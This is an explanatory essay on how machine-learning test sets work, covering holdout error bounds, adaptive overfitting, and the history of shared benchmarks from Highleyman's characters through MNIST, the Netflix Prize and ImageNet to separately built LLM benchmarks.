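# Separating benchmarks from training data: how test sets moved away from the train-test split, and what was lost

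## What a held-out test set is and what it guarantees

A held-out test set is a collection of examples that the builders of a machine-learning system keep out of training so that they can use them to estimate how the system will perform on new examples. For decades, test sets came from a train-test split, in which researchers divided a single dataset into one part for training the system and another used only to measure its performance.

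Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly get their scores differently. One group writes a test. Other groups separately train models on very large collections of text, which they often do not disclose, and someone then runs the models on the test. To judge what was lost in this change, we need to know what the older arrangement guaranteed, and the mathematics is short enough to go through in full.

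### Training error and true error

In machine learning, a model is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the word "cat". A learning method is a procedure that produces such a rule from a training set, a collection of examples that usually come with the right answers. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with a newcomer to an island who tastes some papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, and wants a rule for predicting from those two features alone whether the next papaya at the market will be tasty. The tasted papayas are the training set, and the rule's accuracy on them hardly matters because the newcomer has already eaten them.

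The distribution that the examples come from does matter. It describes how likely each kind of example is, such as how often the market has soft orange papayas or hard green ones, and how often each sort is tasty. The newcomer sees only a sample from it. We usually assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they all come from the same distribution and that picking one papaya does not change the odds for the next.

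The i.i.d. assumption is stronger than it looks. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of American voters. Sampling uniformly at random from the whole electorate would produce an i.i.d. sample, but in practice some voters are unreachable and others decline to answer. The book's other example is a random sample of spoken English sentences, where it is hard even to say what the population is.

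The true error of a model is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a fresh example from the distribution. This is the quantity people want to know, but the one they can compute is the measured error, which is the share of wrong answers on a given set of examples. The measured error on the training set is called the training error, and the generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

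That gap can be so large that a model with zero training error does no better than a coin toss on new papayas. Suppose half the island's papayas are tasty and the newcomer's model is a lookup table. The table lists the exact colour, softness and verdict for every papaya tasted so far, and the answer for any other papaya is "not tasty". Its training error is zero whatever the sample was. But colour and softness vary continuously, so a new papaya practically never matches an entry, and the answer is practically always "not tasty". That answer is wrong for every tasty papaya, so the table's true error is one half.

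Some respectable methods behave like that table. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the answer of the most similar training item. Each training item is most similar to itself, so the training error is always zero (barring identical items with different answers) and carries no information about how good the rule is.

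Neural networks can do the same. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With the correct labels, a standard network classifies every training image correctly and about 86 to 89 per cent of the test images, depending on the training settings. The experimenters then replaced the training labels with random ones and ran the same kind of training. The network again matched every training label, but it classified only 10 per cent of the test images correctly, the same as random guessing. Nobody could have told from the training scores alone which network would work on new images.

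### The holdout estimate

The remedy is to set part of the data aside before training and count mistakes only on that part. This gives the holdout estimate of the true error.

The error measured on a held-out set is an unbiased estimate of the true error, meaning that its average over all the held-out sets one might have drawn equals the true error. Counting mistakes on the training set does not give this guarantee. Seldin explains that held-out items, unlike training items, are interchangeable with new items from the same distribution. Swapping a held-out item for a new one leaves the model unchanged, because the model never depended on that item, so its measured error stays the same on average. Swapping a training item may lead training to produce a different model, and the nearest-neighbour rule certainly changes.

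An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single case. If only one item is held out, the measured error is either 0 or 100 per cent. If all but one are held out, the error is measured very accurately, but the model is terrible, since most methods trained on a single example will give its answer to everything. Seldin offers no general rule for dividing the data between these extremes, but there is a formula for how accurately the error is measured.

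Take a fixed model and a test set of n items, each marked right or wrong. Each item is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the question becomes how many tosses it takes to learn the bias of a coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the answer for any margin t:

P( |measured error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

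Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of an unlucky test set that one is prepared to run, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For example, let δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the size of the usual test set of MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits. Then ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, whose square root is 0.0136. So with 95 per cent confidence, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. With only 100 items the margin would be nearly 14 points, and halving the margin always takes four times as many items. The bound is cautious because it has to hold whatever the true error is. For a model whose true error is 5 per cent, the measured error on 10,000 items typically varies by about 0.2 points.

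People rarely test one model. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all fixed before anyone looks at the test items. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 estimates is badly off is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), so it is enough to allow each model a risk of δ/1,000. For k models the margin becomes

√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

and with k = 1,000 the logarithm rises from 3.69 to about 10.6. The margin is then about 2.3 points, and it covers all 1,000 models at once. A million models would push it only to about 3.0. The number of models enters through a logarithm, which is why a single test set can, at least on paper, serve a whole research community.

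### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the test items are i.i.d. draws from the distribution that the true error refers to. Ten thousand near-copies of one digit would provide much less information about that error than 10,000 independent draws. Each item's score must also lie between fixed limits, as it does when answers are marked 0 or 1 for right or wrong.

The assumption that people break most easily is that the test items had no influence on the model. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) begins by fixing the classifier, because the errors on the test items are i.i.d. only if the classifier is fixed. Seldin stresses that calling some data a "test set" does not ensure this. The 1,000-model calculation likewise requires all 1,000 models to be fixed in advance. If people use earlier scores on the same items to choose new models, the worst-case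 margin grows from the order of √(log k / n) to that of √(k / n), as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains. The resulting inflation of scores is called adaptive overfitting.

These assumptions don't concern how the model was produced. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David emphasize that the bound depends on neither the learning method nor the training set. Guarantees that start from the training error have to add a term for how flexible the family of possible models is, and they tend to be loose. The holdout bound needs no such term, but it requires setting aside data for testing that could otherwise be used for training.

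Since the bound does not depend on the training set, the test items need not come from the same source as the training items. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model trained on any data, as long as the test items are a random sample from some source and did not influence the model. The margin then applies to new items from the test's source. Any advantage a train-test split has over a test from elsewhere must therefore come from something other than the inequality.

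### What a split supplies besides the bound

A held-out test set seems to have three essential properties. This grouping is not standard, and no theorem depends on it, but it makes the later history easier to follow.

1. Same source: the test items come from the same source as the training items.
2. Unseen items: nobody trained on the test items.
3. Common training set: every entrant learns from the same training examples.

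The difference between training error and test error can be read as a generalisation gap only if both sets come from the same source. The MNIST digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose original training set held the handwriting of about two thousand Census Bureau employees, while the test set came from five hundred high school students. A high test error on that split could mean that a method had learned badly, or only that the students wrote differently from the employees. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting the data. Shuffling before a split serves the same purpose, though Seldin mentions a sensible exception for product reviews in date order, where one may prefer to train on the earlier reviews and test on the later ones to find out how much they drift.

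The guarantee is narrow. Hardt and Recht insist that generalisation in this sense means doing well on more data from the same source, and there is no good reason to expect the same performance on data from a different source.

The test items are unseen because each item in the dataset goes into either the training set or the test set. Whoever divides the data has both sets and can check for duplicates, so no outsider has to take a company's word that the test items were kept out of training.

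A common training set matters for comparisons, though neither Hoeffding's bound nor the generalisation gap depends on one. If two teams train on the same 60,000 MNIST digits and one gets a lower test error, better training data cannot be the reason. The difference must come from the kind of model, how the team fitted it, how much effort they spent on tuning, and some luck. The test therefore compares learning methods more than the particular trained models.

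The ranking of methods was also more useful to most readers than the accuracy figures. The chapter *Datasets*, from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes practitioners who look up which class of models does best on a public ranking and then train a model of that class on their own data, instead of using the ranked model itself. According to the same chapter, a bare claim that the best image classifiers are now, say, 95 per cent accurate has no scientific meaning, because the figure depends so heavily on the distribution.

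Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Model builders may do anything they like with the training set, and their models are then ranked by performance on the test set. This freedom is harmless as long as everyone uses the same training set and nobody trains on the test set. Entrants could break this convention by quietly adding data, but the training set they are supposed to use is known.

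### Tests that come from elsewhere

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which a community uses to compare models. MNIST's 10,000 test digits are a benchmark and also a matched test set, meaning that they come from the same source as the accompanying training set. A separate benchmark is one that its makers built independently of the tested models' training data. MMLU is a well-known example, and technology executives now cite its results to shareholders, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Its makers did not obtain its 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions by setting aside part of a language model's training text.

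A separate benchmark does not guarantee any of the three properties. The questions and the training text come from different sources, so a low score may reflect either poor learning or a lack of relevant training text. The people who write the questions do not control the training data, so they cannot keep the questions out of it. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination. Each developer also trains on a different collection, so anyone comparing two scores is comparing finished products, including each one's method, data and any preparation for that kind of test.

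A benchmark built separately from the training data doesn't have these properties automatically, but someone can restore one deliberately, for example by keeping the benchmark secret or by persuading every entrant to train on the same data. Outsiders then need some way to check that this worked.

Hoeffding's bound still gives a margin of about 1.1 points for a single model on 14,042 questions, tighter than on MNIST. It applies to new questions from the same population, provided that the test questions are a random sample of that population and had no influence on the model. For a collection of exam questions, as for spoken English sentences, it is far from clear what the population would be, so a model's score may be a very precise estimate of an undefined quantity.

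Still, researchers had reasons to separate their tests from the training data. A test built separately can include tasks for which no training set exists, and researchers can use it to ask the same questions of models that have nothing else in common. What did they gain, which of the three properties did they lose in practice as well as in theory, and how much of that loss have later methods recovered?

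## 1959 to 2012: from one laboratory's sample to shared datasets with a fixed split

In the late 1950s, researchers who wanted computers to learn from examples called their field pattern recognition, and many worked on reading handwritten letters and digits. Several American laboratories had methods for this, and each tried its method on characters it had collected. Orr and Kang note in *AI as a Sport* (2024), a history of benchmarks, that only a method's creators had evaluated it, so the field could not agree on which methods were better.

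Some of these trials tested a classifier on the same samples used to design it, so a lookup table would have scored 100 per cent. In a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, Richard Duda and Peter Hart wrote that early experimenters had very few samples and often used the same ones for both purposes.

### One method, two results

*Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) described one of the more promising methods of character recognition. Bledsoe and Browning worked at the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque, and their program read characters projected onto a grid of 150 photocells, each of which registered dark or light. The program grouped the photocells at random into 75 pairs, each with four possible states: both dark, both light, or one of each in either order.

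To learn the letter I, the program recorded the state of every pair while an I was on the grid. After several examples, it had a list for each pair showing every state that pair had taken. It kept such lists for 36 characters. To read an unknown character, it gave the letter I one point for every pair whose current state was on that pair's list for I. It scored the other 35 characters the same way and chose the character with the most points out of a possible 75.

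This works only while a letter's shape rules out some states. If the program learns I's of many shapes and positions, more and more pairs will have shown all four states, and those pairs then give I a point whatever is on the grid. Bledsoe and Browning described this as saturation of the memory and listed it as one of the system's two major disadvantages.

Their best-known figure, 78.4 per cent correct, was for hand-printed characters and averaged the results from five random pairings of the photocells. The five results lay between 77.2 and 80.1 per cent. Because all five runs used the same set of characters, this narrow range showed that the choice of pairs made little difference, but not how well the method would read other people's handwriting.

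In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs designed a scanner so that they could compare character-recognition methods before anyone paid to build a machine. Fifty people each wrote the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters. The scanner turned each character into a 12 by 12 grid of black or white points, and the researchers stored the grids on punched cards.

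According to Orr and Kang, Highleyman and Kamentsky's own version of the Sandia method got 19.6 per cent of these characters right. Random guessing among 36 characters would get about 2.8 per cent, so the method had learned something, but its accuracy was a quarter of the published rate.

Both numbers may have been correct, since a test score applies to the source of its test items and these came from two different sources. Saturation may also have contributed to the difference, because fifty people's handwriting varies much more than a handful of alphabets from one laboratory. But anyone who had read only the 1959 paper would have badly misjudged how well the method read strangers' handwriting.

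### Forty writers for training and ten for testing

Bledsoe had expected better results and asked for the data. Highleyman posted the punched cards across the country to Sandia, where Bledsoe trained the program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first train-test split. By adjusting the program's settings, Bledsoe reduced the error to about 60 per cent. The program was therefore right about 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as Highleyman and Kamentsky had found and half as often as Bledsoe and Browning had published. If Bledsoe chose the settings by their results on the ten test writers, the 60 per cent error rate was somewhat too low.

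Bledsoe argued that the sample was too small and suggested that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets. He and Highleyman continued the argument in print. The *'Highleyman's AI' directory*, an online bibliography, lists "further results" from Bledsoe and "further comments" from Highleyman, both from 1961.

A reading machine has to read the writing of people it has no samples from, and dividing the characters by writer tests for that. If Bledsoe had instead set aside 360 of the 1,800 characters at random, the same number that ten writers produced, about four fifths of every test writer's characters would have been in the training set. A program can learn a person's habits from those, such as how large they write, how far the letters lean and how heavily the pen marks the paper, so a random division would probably have made the method look better than it was.

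But the stricter division makes the score less certain. The 360 test characters come from only ten people, so one untidy writer can affect a tenth of the test. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent scores between fixed limits, so we can use it with each writer's error rate as a single score. With n = 10, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is √(3.69/20), or 43 percentage points. It would have been about 7 points if the 360 characters had been independent draws. The true uncertainty was surely well below 43 points, because no writer's error rate is likely to be near 0 or 100 per cent. Even so, ten writers were very few to judge a method on.

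This affects comparisons between methods less, because handwriting that is hard to read is probably hard for every method. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation, a computer maker, used the same 40 training writers and ten test writers as Bledsoe and got an error rate of 41.7 per cent. John Munson, Duda and Hart, at the Stanford Research Institute, later ran some of the most extensive experiments on the data. Their baseline, a nearest-neighbour classifier, had an error rate of 47.5 per cent. They then trained a more elaborate classifier on 84 features of each image, which recorded edges at various angles in various parts of the grid, and got error rates of 31.7 per cent on all 36 characters and 12 per cent on digits alone.

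Munson's group also asked people to read the characters in an informal experiment, and the readers got 15.7 per cent wrong. The best program made about twice as many mistakes, and much of the remaining error probably came from the images, because a 12-by-12 grid is too coarse to distinguish some characters. The group recommended a grid of at least 20 by 20 points, and hundreds or even thousands of examples of each character.

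By 1963 Highleyman was offering a copy of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a proper standard would need more careful design. He left pattern recognition that year. Hardt and Recht estimate that there may have been fewer than twenty copies in total.

### How to divide a small sample

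Before he left, Highleyman also studied the testing procedure itself, and Hardt and Recht credit him with the first formal study of train-test splits. His paper *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) starts from the procedure that was popular by then. An experimenter designs the machine with one set of sample patterns, tests it on another, and uses the share of misread patterns to estimate the probability of error. Highleyman asked whether this was the best available estimate, how good it was, and how it improved as the sample grew.

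He treated two cases separately, according to whether the experimenter knows how often each class of pattern occurs in use. This matters because his own data had 50 examples of every character, while in English text E is far more common than Q. Suppose a machine misreads 5 per cent of E's and 50 per cent of Q's. On a test with equal numbers of the two, its error rate is 27.5 per cent. On text with a hundred E's for every Q it is about 5.4 per cent. Someone who knows the frequencies can measure the error e on each of the m classes separately and weight it by that class's share p of the text:

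error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

Someone who does not know the frequencies needs test patterns that occur in the right proportions already.

An experimenter with a fixed sample also has to decide how much of it to hold out. If Bledsoe had tested on 25 writers instead of ten, he would have measured the error more accurately, but with only 25 writers left to train on, the program would have been worse. Cross-validation largely avoids this trade-off. The experimenter divides the sample into equal blocks, trains on all but one, tests on the block left out, and repeats this until every block has been tested on, then averages the results to estimate the error. With five blocks of ten writers, each round trains on 40 writers, and all 50 are eventually used for testing.

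Five-fold cross-validation requires five rounds of training. The average result also describes five slightly different models, and the five results are not independent because the training sets overlap. Still, cross-validation was an obvious choice when data were scarce. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, wrote that researchers had long used it to get more "mileage" out of a dataset.

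Grother also pointed out how cross-validation can fail. If someone appends a complete copy of a dataset to the original and cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on the result in consecutive blocks, the classifier cannot make any mistakes, because the training set contains a copy of every test item. Neither cross-validation nor an ordinary split keeps test items unseen unless somebody has looked for duplicates first.

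### Speech recognition and a neutral examiner

Highleyman's data let researchers find out whose method was better, but the revival of shared datasets in the 1980s had more to do with money. During the 1960s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had given AI laboratories millions of dollars, often without asking for timelines or justifications. The results fell far short of the promises. John Pierce, a vice-president at Bell Labs, summed up the mood: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." In the 1970s the funding largely ended.

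In 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, found a way to fund speech recognition again. Everyone in his programme would work on the same precisely defined task, with shared data and a numerical score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was not competing, would do the scoring. A funder could then follow progress without relying on the engineers' accounts of their own work.

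ISIP's *Common Evaluation*, a page written for a pattern recognition course, describes this kind of test. Participants receive training data typical of the application, a development set for trying out their systems, and a final set whose answers only the evaluating organisation knows. The organisation then marks their systems' answers to the final set.

At first, some government agencies doubted that measurement would help if the technology did not work, and researchers complained that being tested was like being back in first grade. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories later joined the evaluations without DARPA money. Researchers who had objected to a test twice a year later tested themselves every hour on data they had set aside. Hardt and Recht quote the language researcher Kenneth Church, who credits Wayne's scheme with making the research "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

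A team that tests its system every hour can easily overfit the development set, because each score influences the next change to the system. A final test set that only the evaluator can score protects against this. If a team has only adapted to its own development set, the team and its funder will find out at the next official evaluation.

The programme also paid for one of the oldest speech benchmarks, TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences, and it came divided into fixed training and test parts. Laboratories that used it no longer had to record their own speakers or decide which of them to hold out. Because the publishers released both parts together, they relied on users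 not to train on the test part.

TIMIT also shows how little a matched test set can reveal about people outside the dataset. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70 per cent were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. Only 26 were black, so trouble recognising black speakers would have lowered a recogniser's score very little. Hardt and Recht are not surprised that early speech recognisers showed strong demographic and racial biases.

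### The UCI repository

Machine learning researchers outside speech had no DARPA programme to supply them with common data. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who was studying nearest-neighbour methods, began collecting datasets to compare these methods with decision trees, which classify an item by a series of questions about its features. In 1987 he put the datasets online for anyone to download. He told Hardt and Recht that he thought it "ridiculous" that nobody had yet provided such a service.

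The UCI Machine Learning Repository let researchers compare a new method with published results on the same task. Its most popular dataset, which the statistician Ronald Fisher used in 1936, has measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. Researchers had all the labels and could choose their own train-test split or use cross-validation. Two papers might therefore divide the same flowers differently, so their error rates would not be strictly comparable.

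The repository's convenience soon drew complaints. At a workshop at the 1995 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lorenza Saitta protested that it let people publish dull papers that made a slight change to an existing algorithm and reported a small but significant improvement. Researchers have made much the same complaint about benchmarks ever since. The complaint is about what people choose to work on, so a more careful split would not resolve it.

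### How MNIST got a matched test set

The larger character dataset that Munson, Duda and Hart had asked for took decades to arrive. In the early 1990s, NIST staff distributed forms for people to fill in by hand and digitised the results. MNIST was built from this data, but the people who gathered it got little credit. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2024), in *DMLR*, counted fewer than 150 citations for the original NIST publications, compared with 60,000 for the paper that people usually cite for MNIST.

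NIST first used the handwriting in a competition. In the spring of 1992 it hosted a conference on character recognition for the census and sent every participant two collections. The first had labelled characters from 2,100 writers, all permanent field staff of the Census Bureau, and participants could train on it. The second had unlabelled characters from 500 high school students. Participants ran their systems on the students' characters and sent the answers to NIST for scoring.

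Systems trained only on the census staff's digits generally did worse than those whose makers had added other data, some of it possibly proprietary. The students came from more varied backgrounds than the staff, and not all of them tried very hard. They also wrote far more sevens with a bar through the stem, a European style that was rare in the staff's digits.

Grother then measured how much the two populations differed. He took the digits of 500 writers from each and divided each group into ten blocks of 50 writers. He trained the same kind of nearest-neighbour classifier on 450 writers at a time and tested it on blocks of 50, both within a population and across the two. These were the average error rates:

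| Training writers | Tested on census staff | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census staff | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A laboratory that trained on the staff's digits and tested on the students' would see only the 6.8 per cent error. With the whole table, we can divide that error roughly between the method and the mismatch between training and test writers. The classifier gets only 1.7 per cent wrong on new staff writers, so it generalises well within the population it learned from. The students' digits are harder, since even a classifier trained on other students gets 3.8 per cent of them wrong. That accounts for about 2 of the 5 extra points, and the other 3 come from training on staff rather than students.

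The mismatch mostly affected classifiers trained on the staff. A classifier trained on students did at least as well on the staff as on other students, and Grother concluded that the students' set was the more general of the two. He also looked for a measure of difficulty that did not depend on a classifier, but the amount of variation between images was not a reliable one. The students' digits varied 11 per cent more than the staff's, which fits the error rates. But the staff's capital letters varied more than the students', and a classifier trained on the staff still did about 5 points worse on the students.

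The computer scientists Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made MNIST by mixing digits written by census staff with digits written by students before dividing them into a training set and a test set. They also scaled and centred every digit in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The mixing made the two sets match, but it meant that nobody could use MNIST to test whether a system trained on census staff's digits would also work on students' digits, which someone planning to install such a system might well want to know.

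A 1998 paper introduced MNIST, which its makers intended for comparing methods. LeCun kept an informal list of results on his website, and Hardt and Recht reproduce it as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier got 12 per cent of the test digits wrong, and a basic nearest-neighbour method got 5 per cent wrong. LeNet-5, LeCun's neural network, which checks every part of an image for the same small shapes, got 0.95 per cent wrong. When its makers added distorted copies of the training digits, the error fell to 0.8 per cent. The list marked such entries, so readers could see when the training examples had changed as well as the method.

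Most of those differences are far too large to be due to chance. The last is less clear, because error rates of 0.95 and 0.8 per cent on 10,000 digits differ by only 15 errors, and chance alone typically changes the number of errors by about 10 when the rate is near 1 per cent. As methods improved, their rankings depended increasingly on a few dozen difficult digits whose labels anyone could look up.

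### The Netflix Prize and the ImageNet challenge

Duda and Hart had already warned in their textbook against both testing on the training data and "training on the testing data", an early name for adaptive overfitting. They added that the second problem often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples.

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, guarded against it when it opened a competition in October 2006. The company recommended films based on customers' one-to-five-star ratings, and its engineers had run out of ways to improve the predictions. It offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its system's accuracy by 10 per cent. Entrants could train on about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films.

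Netflix kept about three million further ratings secret. *Datasets* explains that half of these were used to compute a public ranking during the competition, and the other half decided the winner. However much teams adapted to the ranking, this would not help them on the second half, which never contributed to a published score. Netflix could therefore offer a large sum to strangers and pay only for an improvement it had confirmed itself. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

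The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the 10 per cent mark in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never put the complete solution into service. Orr and Kang report that its engineers did not think the extra accuracy justified the work. Netflix had also started streaming films in 2007 and could see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished, so predicting star ratings, the skill that the secret ratings tested, was less important than it had been in 2006.

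Sharing a training set also created a privacy risk that had not arisen with handwritten digits. A competition with a common training set requires the company to give that set to everyone, even if it keeps the test set secret. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the customers by matching their ratings with reviews on a public film website. Lawsuits and a government inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a second competition it had already announced.

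Computer vision had its own yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It drew on ImageNet, a collection of pictures found through image searches, mostly of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and sorted under nouns from a dictionary-like database. About 49,000 paid online workers from 167 countries checked whether each picture matched its noun. The organisers used 1,000 categories for the main task and supplied the training images. The categories were peculiar, with 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (a groom, a baseball player and a scuba diver), partly because researchers wanted to try telling very similar things apart.

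In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition and beat every other entrant by a wide margin. Every team had access to the competition's training images, so rivals could not easily attribute the win to private photographs. This was the kind of comparison Highleyman had wanted, on a far larger scale, and it helped persuade the field to adopt deep learning.

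### The training set as part of the benchmark

All these tests came with something to learn from. The numbers grew enormously over the decades, but the arrangement changed rather little:

| Test | For training | For testing | Who had the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highleyman's characters, as Bledsoe divided them | 1,440 characters from 40 writers | 360 characters from 10 writers | Anyone with the cards |
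| NIST's census conference, 1992 | Characters from 2,100 writers, optional | Characters from 500 other writers | NIST |
| MNIST, 1998 | 60,000 digits | 10,000 digits | Everyone |
| Netflix Prize, 2006 | About 100 million ratings | About 3 million ratings | Netflix |

The 1992 conference was an exception. The people whose handwriting was in its test set came from another population, and entrants could train on any data they had, so a good result might reflect a better method or a better private collection of handwriting. Text search was another exception, because a search system can rank documents by the words they share with a query without first being trained on a matching set. In 1992 DARPA and NIST also began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of yearly workshops with shared tasks and datasets.

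Elsewhere, researchers who used a benchmark normally used its training set too, and "a model trained on ImageNet" became a standard description. By 2024 the word "benchmark" covered much more. Orr and Kang adopt a definition under which a benchmark must have "at least test data, sometimes also training data".

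## 2011 to 2020: what test sets matched to the training data showed and missed

MNIST's test labels were public from the start, and most ImageNet papers reported accuracy on 50,000 images whose labels anyone could download. For years, researchers trained a model, checked its score on these images, changed something and checked again. If this process had fitted models to the particular images in the test sets, much of the apparent progress in image recognition after 2012 would not have been real.

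Critics also worried that a model might score well on a matched test set by learning peculiarities the set shared with the training data, instead of learning the task. Fresh items from the same source could not settle this, because they would share those peculiarities too.

### Training on the testing data

Duda and Hart warned in their 1973 textbook about classifiers that go through "a long series of refinements guided by the results of repeated testing". In 2017, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman were still advising readers of their well-known textbook to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Hardly anyone follows this advice, and according to *Datasets*, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

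Adaptive overfitting arises when a team keeps every change that raises its test score. Some of those changes help on any data, but others raise the score only because they happen to suit these particular test items. Information about the test items then reaches the model through the scores, even though nobody trained the model on those items.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how bad it can get. The attacker enters a competition with yes-or-no answers and doesn't even look at the questions:

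1. Submit k lists of random answers and note each list's score.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50 per cent.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each question, the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Suppose the test has 4,000 questions and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers. Their scores average 50 per cent and typically deviate from it by 0.8 points. The attacker keeps the 500 or so lists that score above 50 per cent. These average about 50.6 per cent, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any one question. A majority vote of the 500 lists amplifies this advantage, and the final list scores about 61 per cent. On new questions it would score 50 per cent, because the lists it combines are random.

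In general, the attack inflates the final score by an amount of order √(k/n), which is the worst case for a reused test of n items. If the attacker had fixed every list in advance, the inflation would have stayed within the √(log k / n) margin, which here is 3.6 points at 95 per cent confidence. The attack inflates the score by about three times that much, although only the last of its 1,001 submissions uses earlier scores.

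Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved rapidly as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near one half.

Hardt and Recht show that the result can't be much worse than this. A test of n items has only n + 1 possible scores, so someone with a fixed strategy has at most n + 1 possible second models, (n + 1)² possible third models, and no more than (n + 1)^k models over k rounds. The strategy determines this collection before anyone draws the test items, so the union bound applies to it. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which is now k · ln(n + 1), and the margin is of the order of √(k · ln(n + 1) / n). On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the margin is about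 7 points after ten rounds and 68 points after 1,000, which guarantees practically nothing. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the margin was 2.3 points.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that cross-validation doesn't prevent overfitting when an analyst uses it to pick promising variables and then validates the final classifier on the same data. Until then, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set after every decision that depended on the old one.

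Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, limits how much entrants can learn about the test set from their scores. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the margin is one percentage point, the announced error can fall at most a hundred times, so entrants rarely learn something new, however often they submit. With a suitable margin, the error of the best announced score after k submissions on a test set of n examples is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrants use. The drawback is that entrants never find out exactly how well an unsuccessful model did. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

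### New test sets for old benchmarks

The theory describes what could go wrong if people used the scores as cleverly as possible, but finding out what had happened in practice required new test items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two main image benchmarks, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and added ImageNet, the larger one, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

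The researchers tried to repeat the original data collection step by step. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection, matched the keywords behind each class, and had two of their own team do the labelling that students had done originally. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. At least ten paid online workers looked at each candidate image, following instructions close to the old ones. The researchers then ran models from a decade of work on the new images.

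Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | The best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
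| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | The best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write E(old) and E(new) for a model's error on the two test sets, and E(D) and E(D′) for its true error on the distributions behind them. Then

E(new) − E(old) = [E(D) − E(old)] + [E(D′) − E(D)] + [E(new) − E(D′)]

The first bracket is the loss in accuracy from reusing the test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is random sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for at most about one percentage point.

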